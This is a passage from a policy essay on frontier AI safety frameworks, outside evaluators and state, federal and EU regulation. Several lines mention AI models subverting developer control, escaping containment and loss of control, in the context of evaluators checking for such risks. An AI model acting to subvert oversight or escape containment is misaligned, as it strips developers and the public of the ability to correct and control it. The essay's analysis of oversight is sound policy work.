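Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason for caution, since it was giving outsiders access to unreleased models a few months after a serious security incident.

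The sequence fits two of the explanations for why companies differ. OpenAI copied a competitor's promise, as it would in a race to the top. It then offered much less than its chief executive had promised, as we would expect under the signaling view if more people read the promise than the terms.

### What outside access adds

Outside evaluators raise the expected penalty for a false promise because they make it more likely that someone will notice. In the earlier example of a pause promise, a careless company stopped promising once the penalty in lost trust for dropping the promise exceeded about 33. That figure assumed people always noticed. If they noticed only half the time, the penalty would have to be about 67 to have the same effect.

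Evaluators can also produce results that people can compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. The companies' own reports lack this common basis. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or disprove. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will examine the claim that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. If Anthropic made the same claim and Apollo tested it in the same way, readers could compare the two companies on that point, which they can't do from the frameworks alone.

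The current terms don't allow many such comparisons. METR's six people at Anthropic have broad access, while OpenAI has split a narrower job among four organizations. METR has the best chance of comparing the two companies because it works at both, but it would need similar evidence from each and permission to publish enough of it to support the comparison.

### Limits on independence and publication

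Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR for conflicts of interest. He also thinks METR has too few people. Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, he points out, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

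METR's researchers have harshly criticized Anthropic's evidence, and METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold when the company said it hadn't. But METR has agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so nobody has seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep. Anthropic could then end its arrangement with METR, though that would alarm anyone paying attention.

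Redactions are a more immediate problem. When Anthropic redacted METR's evidence about the pace of Anthropic's AI research, METR could disclose the redaction, but readers had to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. That could make the committee better informed, but the public won't know whether it acts on the findings.

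Companies can also delay bad news. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own framework, because publicity may be what gets the company to fix the problem.

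A narrow scope can leave evaluators with nothing definite to publish. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its pilot, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Nightingale's concerns that the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Readers could easily mistake an inconclusive report for one that found no problems. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, which should help readers tell the difference. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

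## What each reading implies for regulation

Lawmakers have to act before anyone settles why the frameworks differ. California, New York and the European Union have already written rules about them, and Congress may take up the subject in 2027. But the four explanations imply different laws, and a law that suits one could do harm if another is true.

### A different law for each explanation

If the companies chose their differences deliberately, lawmakers should leave most of them alone but standardize how developers report results. For example, a law requiring every developer to list its safeguards in advance would end the comparison between that approach and justifying safeguards case by case before anyone knew which worked better. Under standardized reporting, each developer would say beforehand what each of its rules is supposed to achieve, then publish results on the same few measures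 as its rivals. Some minimum standards would still be necessary, because the people at risk from a failed experiment never agreed to take part in it.

If the differences are signals, a framework's wording deserves little weight until someone checks that the developer follows it or breaking it has serious consequences. A legislature can help by requiring outside audits, punishing misleading statements and protecting employees who report violations. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, which would make the audit another signal. New York plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new AI office. A legislature could fund auditors through a similar charge and let the regulator assign them.

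If competition is weakening the terms, developers need a common minimum standard that leaves each free to be stricter. Lawmakers shouldn't set it by copying the clauses the frameworks share, because those may be the ones companies find easiest to accept. For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had competitor clauses by April 2025, and a legislature that treated these as best practice would let the least careful developer set the standard.

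A floor also needs a baseline that rivals can't move. California's law has one in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that people can already get from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of AI model behind today's chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same one.

If nobody planned the differences, regulators should standardize measurement before setting legal thresholds. Thresholds written now might only preserve accidents of drafting. Regulators could start by fixing how much computing power testers may use, which year's tools they compare a model with, and when timing begins in a test. This doesn't require agreement on how much danger is acceptable. The work would go faster for some risks than others. When Anterola and colleagues tried to harmonize thresholds, they found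 much better evidence for a minimum threshold for hacking than for one for biological weapons.

A legislature loses much more by mistaking a race to the bottom for an experiment than by making the opposite mistake and setting a modest minimum standard. Companies can still try different rules above a minimum, whereas standards will fall if the legislature only collects data during a race. A modest minimum therefore makes sense even for a lawmaker who thinks most of the differences are deliberate. A detailed one is riskier because it could turn an accident of drafting into law.

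### When six companies agree

Lawmakers naturally look for clauses that many companies have adopted. How much this tells them depends on how the companies came to agree.

Suppose a clause appears in six frameworks, and a lawmaker initially thinks it is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose also that a company deciding independently adopts a good clause 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time (these numbers are invented). One adoption then makes the odds about 2.3 to 1 that the clause is good. Six independent adoptions raise the odds to (0.7/0.3)^6, or about 161 to 1.

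Suppose one company thought about the clause and the other five copied it without checking. Those five would have copied a bad clause just as readily, so their adoptions add no evidence that the clause is good. The odds that it is good are still 2.3 to 1, which leaves a 30% chance that it is bad.

| How the six companies came to adopt the clause | Odds that it is good |
|---|---|
| All six decided independently | 161 to 1 |
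| Three decided independently and three copied | 12.7 to 1 |
| One decided, and five copied after a light check | 7.1 to 1 |
| One decided, and five copied without checking | 2.3 to 1 |
| All six adopted it because it was convenient | 1 to 1 |

With the light check in the third row, a company copying a clause always keeps a good one and rejects a bad one a fifth of the time. Even this check triples the odds.

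In the last row, each company would have been equally likely to adopt the clause whether it was good or bad for the public. Six companies could each independently decide that they want the right to match a careless rival, but their agreement would show only that they have similar interests.

The frameworks probably fall somewhere in the middle of the table. The companies read one another's policies, and several drew on METR's original proposal, so lawmakers should ask when each company adopted a clause and what reasons it gave. One company that dropped a rule after a year of use and explained why may be better evidence about that rule than five companies that never tried it.

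California law gives some weight to agreement among companies. The legislature described publishing a framework as an industry best practice, and developers must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. This could become circular if companies copy a clause from one another until it counts as consensus, and the law then points newcomers toward it.

### What the existing rules require

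California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all require or expect a safety framework, but they differ in how much they let the company decide.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a framework must contain | The company's approach to ten topics | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Measurable tiers of risk, including one that no current model has reached |
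| Whether anyone judges its substance | Mostly no. The state enforces publication and observance | Mostly no, but a regulator can write further rules | Partly. The framework must meet the Code's criteria, but the company sets its own tiers |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | In use, as a voluntary way to meet binding duties |

The California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a safety framework from any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security for model weights, internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must describe its thresholds but can choose where to set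 them.

The developer must then follow its published framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies had learned something or were backsliding. The 30-day rule helps because a dated justification lets outsiders check what else was happening at the company when it changed the framework.

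California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to persuade such a company to keep a promise that delays its best model by months, though an official finding that it had broken the promise might do more.

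Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 aligned the act with the California law.

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act explicitly counts a developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write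 its own rules.

Those rules could give the words "in detail" some practical effect. California might accept Google DeepMind's phrase "appropriate governance function" as a description of internal governance, while a New York regulator could ask who serves in that function and what they can refuse.

California and New York both considered mandatory audits and then left them out. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version also omits the audits that earlier drafts included.

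State Senator Gounardes has since introduced two bills to fill these gaps in New York. *An Act to amend the general business law* deals with outside verification that a developer is following its framework. The other, from May 2026, would set minimum standards for the frameworks themselves. That would be the bigger change, because the state would judge whether a framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it.

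The EU's Code prescribes more of what a framework should contain. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company should define its tiers by measurable capabilities, estimate when it might build a model that passes the highest one, and set points during development that trigger more testing. The company has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing those duties in August 2026.

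### One document for the law and another for ambitions

OpenAI now keeps its legal duties and its own safety policy in separate documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, is the framework it must follow under California law. It is also the public summary, in Europe, of the safety and security framework that the Code of Practice calls for. Practices that go beyond the law stay in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy.

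Where a developer makes a promise affects whether a state can enforce it. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The safeguards section of OpenAI's legal framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable and allows continued development when the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't repeat the duty to halt. If OpenAI ignored that duty, California might struggle to show that it had broken its legal framework. The state could still argue that OpenAI had misled the public. The law forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

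Although weaker in some ways, the legal document covers harmful manipulation, nuclear and radiological weapons, and loss of control, none of which has its own threshold in the Preparedness Framework. It also counts much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. The law has therefore made OpenAI address some risks that its own policy left out. It hasn't made OpenAI address them well, since the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

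The European rule about tiers may have more effect. OpenAI's highest cyber tier has the same wording as its Critical threshold, which Astra met in September. If the Code requires a tier that has not yet been reached for each risk, OpenAI needs to describe something more dangerous than Astra, unless it has already done so. Without the rule, a company could easily put that off, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with defining the safeguards for their highest levels.

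A company can have good reasons to keep two documents. The laws define a frontier model partly by computing power, which the company may find too crude. It may also want to revise its own policy faster than its legal one, and it might promise more in a document that doesn't expose it to fines. But the public may wrongly assume that the state enforces the more ambitious document.

Observers can watch where companies put new commitments. Anthropic, for example, has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. California could fine the company for skipping the wait if Anthropic adds it to its compliance framework, but the state would have a harder case if the wait appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

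### The risks of copying and of waiting

A legislature that had copied Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required a testing schedule that Anthropic found counterproductive within about a year, and a safety buffer whose size nobody could justify. Anthropic fixed these problems in a new version, but amending a statute usually takes much longer. The same law would, however, have kept the pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in 2026. Copying a framework into law preserves its strict terms along with its mistakes, so how bad the result would be depends on which clauses the legislature chose.

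Even the best clauses might not be enough, since a company that combined the best existing practice on every one of Stelling and colleagues' criteria would score only 54%. They suggest that current frameworks are better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

Copying a company's framework into law could also favor incumbents, as critics of the companies' motives have warned. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reduce this danger with their $500 million revenue test, which exempts most startups. But if lawmakers required one large developer's committee structure or test methods, that developer could still gain an advantage, because its rivals would have to change theirs.

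It is harder to avoid discouraging ambitious promises. Both states punish developers for breaking their own frameworks, so each extra promise adds risk. Suppose each promise has a 5% chance of being broken by accident in a given year, and each lapse costs the company 2 units in fines, legal fees and bad press. A company with 4 promises expects to lose 0.4 units a year, while one with 30 expects to lose 3. The second company may be just as careful, but its lawyers will still advise it to promise less or use vaguer words. A common minimum standard limits this problem because no company can then avoid the risk by promising almost nothing. Regulators could also punish companies much more for hiding a lapse than for the lapse itself.

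Waiting to regulate also has dangers. When only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* supported them but warned that they might make government action seem less urgent, and that private commitments couldn't replace public policy. Since then, an OpenAI model has reached the company's highest danger level for hacking, and Anthropic has said it met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

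The usual argument for waiting, that lawmakers will know more later, holds only if someone is collecting evidence they can compare. California and New York require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but each company assesses its models against its own thresholds. Two more years under these rules might therefore add little knowledge about which framework works best, even though developers would publish many more documents.

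Lawmakers can reduce both dangers by acting now and giving a regulator the power to update the details. California has done this only for whom the law covers. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Nobody has a similar duty to recommend criteria for a good threshold.

### What OpenAI asked for

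OpenAI wants the states to agree first and Congress to follow. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that builds on the state laws. In July, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called this approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Under this approach, states pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard. California supplied the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures.

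A single standard would be easier to follow than many conflicting ones, and Lehane argues that it would let companies spend more on safety and less on compliance. But legislatures copy clauses too, and New York's findings repeat parts of California's almost word for word. If ten more states pass the same law because the first three did, Congress will learn little from them about whether it works.

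By September OpenAI was asking for more regulation. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting. It conceded that frontier developers, OpenAI among them, "largely set their own rules". OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including one on organizations that assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind about some of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that the request resembled rules the European Union had just agreed to scale back.

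The main objection, made in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is that OpenAI's June blueprint specifies preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted preemption first, the state rules could disappear before anyone had built their replacement. Lehane did write in September that harmonizing the rules doesn't mean freezing them.

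### Anthropic's draft bill and its later principles

Anthropic's proposals changed a great deal within six weeks. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing privately to lawmakers. In November, Amodei published five legislative principles that went much further than the draft.

| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
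| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, and whom developers may pay | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| When the government can block a model | When it convinces a federal court that the model poses an imminent risk of a very large disaster | When the model poses an unacceptable risk, after a defined administrative process |
| Pace of development | Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn its ideas on pacing into law | A limit on self-improvement, and rules to moderate the industry's overall pace |

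Under the draft bill described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it showed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds match California's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, rather than when the government can act. Tests of dangerous capabilities often give ambiguous results, so a government that had to prove imminent danger would often have to let the model go ahead.

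Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, sets out the other objections to the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the legal researcher Charlie Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Because the bill would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

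Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on company security and with ways to handle models that escape containment. But he judged it weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that sets standards for evaluators. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

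Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language at lawmakers' request and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers would still treat such a draft as a template. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

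Amodei's November principles meet several of these objections. As reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), developers would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testing would be mandatory, and the government could block internal training as well as commercial releases. Every frontier developer would also have to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection could endanger everyone.

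On the signaling view, the October draft is better evidence than the November principles of what Anthropic would accept, because the company wrote it for lawmakers and didn't expect the public to read it. But Anthropic may instead have changed its mind after the backlash, or been working on the stronger ideas all along. A revised bill would help settle this. If it gives the government the blocking power Amodei described, the November principles were more than publicity.

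The principles may not become law soon. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described an unfavorable reception outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to cooperate. Until Congress acts, the state laws matter more than one would expect from their modest fines.

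### Measures that make sense under every explanation

The most useful measure under either explanation would be to require developers to run a small set of common tests and report the results in the same format, along with the dates on which each model reached a threshold and its safeguards began working. These reports would provide the missing results if the frameworks are policy experiments, and show which frameworks are empty if they are signals. They would also show whether rivals follow when one company cuts back its safety measures, and whether differently worded thresholds ever lead to different decisions. Developers could keep their own tests, and regulators could replace the common ones when they no longer suited newer models.

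Outside checks are nearly as widely useful, provided the developer doesn't control the evaluators. The regulator should assign evaluators or at least license them, and they should be free to publish their conclusions even when security requires them to withhold the evidence. An honest company loses little from this and gains a way to prove its honesty.

Lawmakers could also extend California's 30-day rule. A developer that changes a commitment should have to say whether the new version is stricter or looser and what evidence prompted the change. It should also have to disclose whenever it relies on a rival's weaker safeguards to justify a decision, as OpenAI and Anthropic already promise to do in some cases. This would cost very little and wouldn't force any company to adopt another's policy.

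A narrow floor also belongs on the list, but only where the measurements support it. For hacking, it could use the simulated-attack test that Anterola and colleagues proposed. For biological weapons, a numerical threshold would be mostly guesswork, so the law might for now require developers to run comparable studies and share the results confidentially with the regulator. Neither rule should depend on what rivals have released, and the regulator should have to review both every year.

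A federal law should override the state rules only after its own tests, evaluators and enforcement are working. Otherwise Congress could replace the few obligations that developers have now with a system that is not yet in operation.
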